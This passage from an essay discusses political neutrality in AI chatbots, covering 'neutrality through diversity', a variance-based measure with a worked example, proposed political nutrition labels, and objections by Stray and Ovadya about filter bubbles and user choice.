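Users could also make the list unnecessary. If some chatbots were openly conservative, others socialist and others religious, people could pick one they liked or compare several. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity". No official would have to recognise the legalists as a side, because anyone could offer a legalist chatbot. A small group might not need its own company, since it could instruct an existing model to answer from its point of view.

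Fisher and colleagues define this kind of neutrality by how much the systems' answers vary:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\{M_i(x)\}) > k$$

Here $M_i(x)$ is the answer of system $i$ to question $x$, and $k$ is a minimum level of variation. A market can have high variation without having a chatbot for every position. Suppose four chatbots' answers on immigration lie at 0, 33, 67 and 100 on a scale from closed to open borders. Their variance is about 1,390. If the middle two moved to opposite ends, the variance would rise to 2,500, even though the market would then serve only two hostile camps and people with moderate views would have lost their chatbots.

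Users also have to know which way each system leans. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on, for example, economic issues, social issues, or support for the establishment. They leave open who should design the label and therefore choose which disagreements it shows. A label that showed only left and right would make the legalists as hard to identify as a two-sided survey does.

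Stray doesn't object to people building and selling partisan AI, but he doesn't think it solves the problem of neutrality. It would direct people into "congenial filter bubbles", and partisan designers need defaults for unforeseen disputes too. Socialists may have no shared view about Nagorno-Karabakh, for example, but a socialist chatbot would still have to answer. Ovadya similarly objects to letting people choose how social media ranks the posts they see. Each user might be happier, but division harms everyone, including people who chose well. He would allow choice only among options that meet a common safety standard, as with cars.

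The defenders of user choice whom Ovadya cites admit that it could divide Americans further, but they consider concentrated platform power the greater danger. Their argument is strongest where one company dominates and its list is hard to challenge. User choice would give a real alternative to users whose views that company ignores, but it would do much less for people who don't use a chatbot and are still affected by its answers, such as a minority that it demeans.
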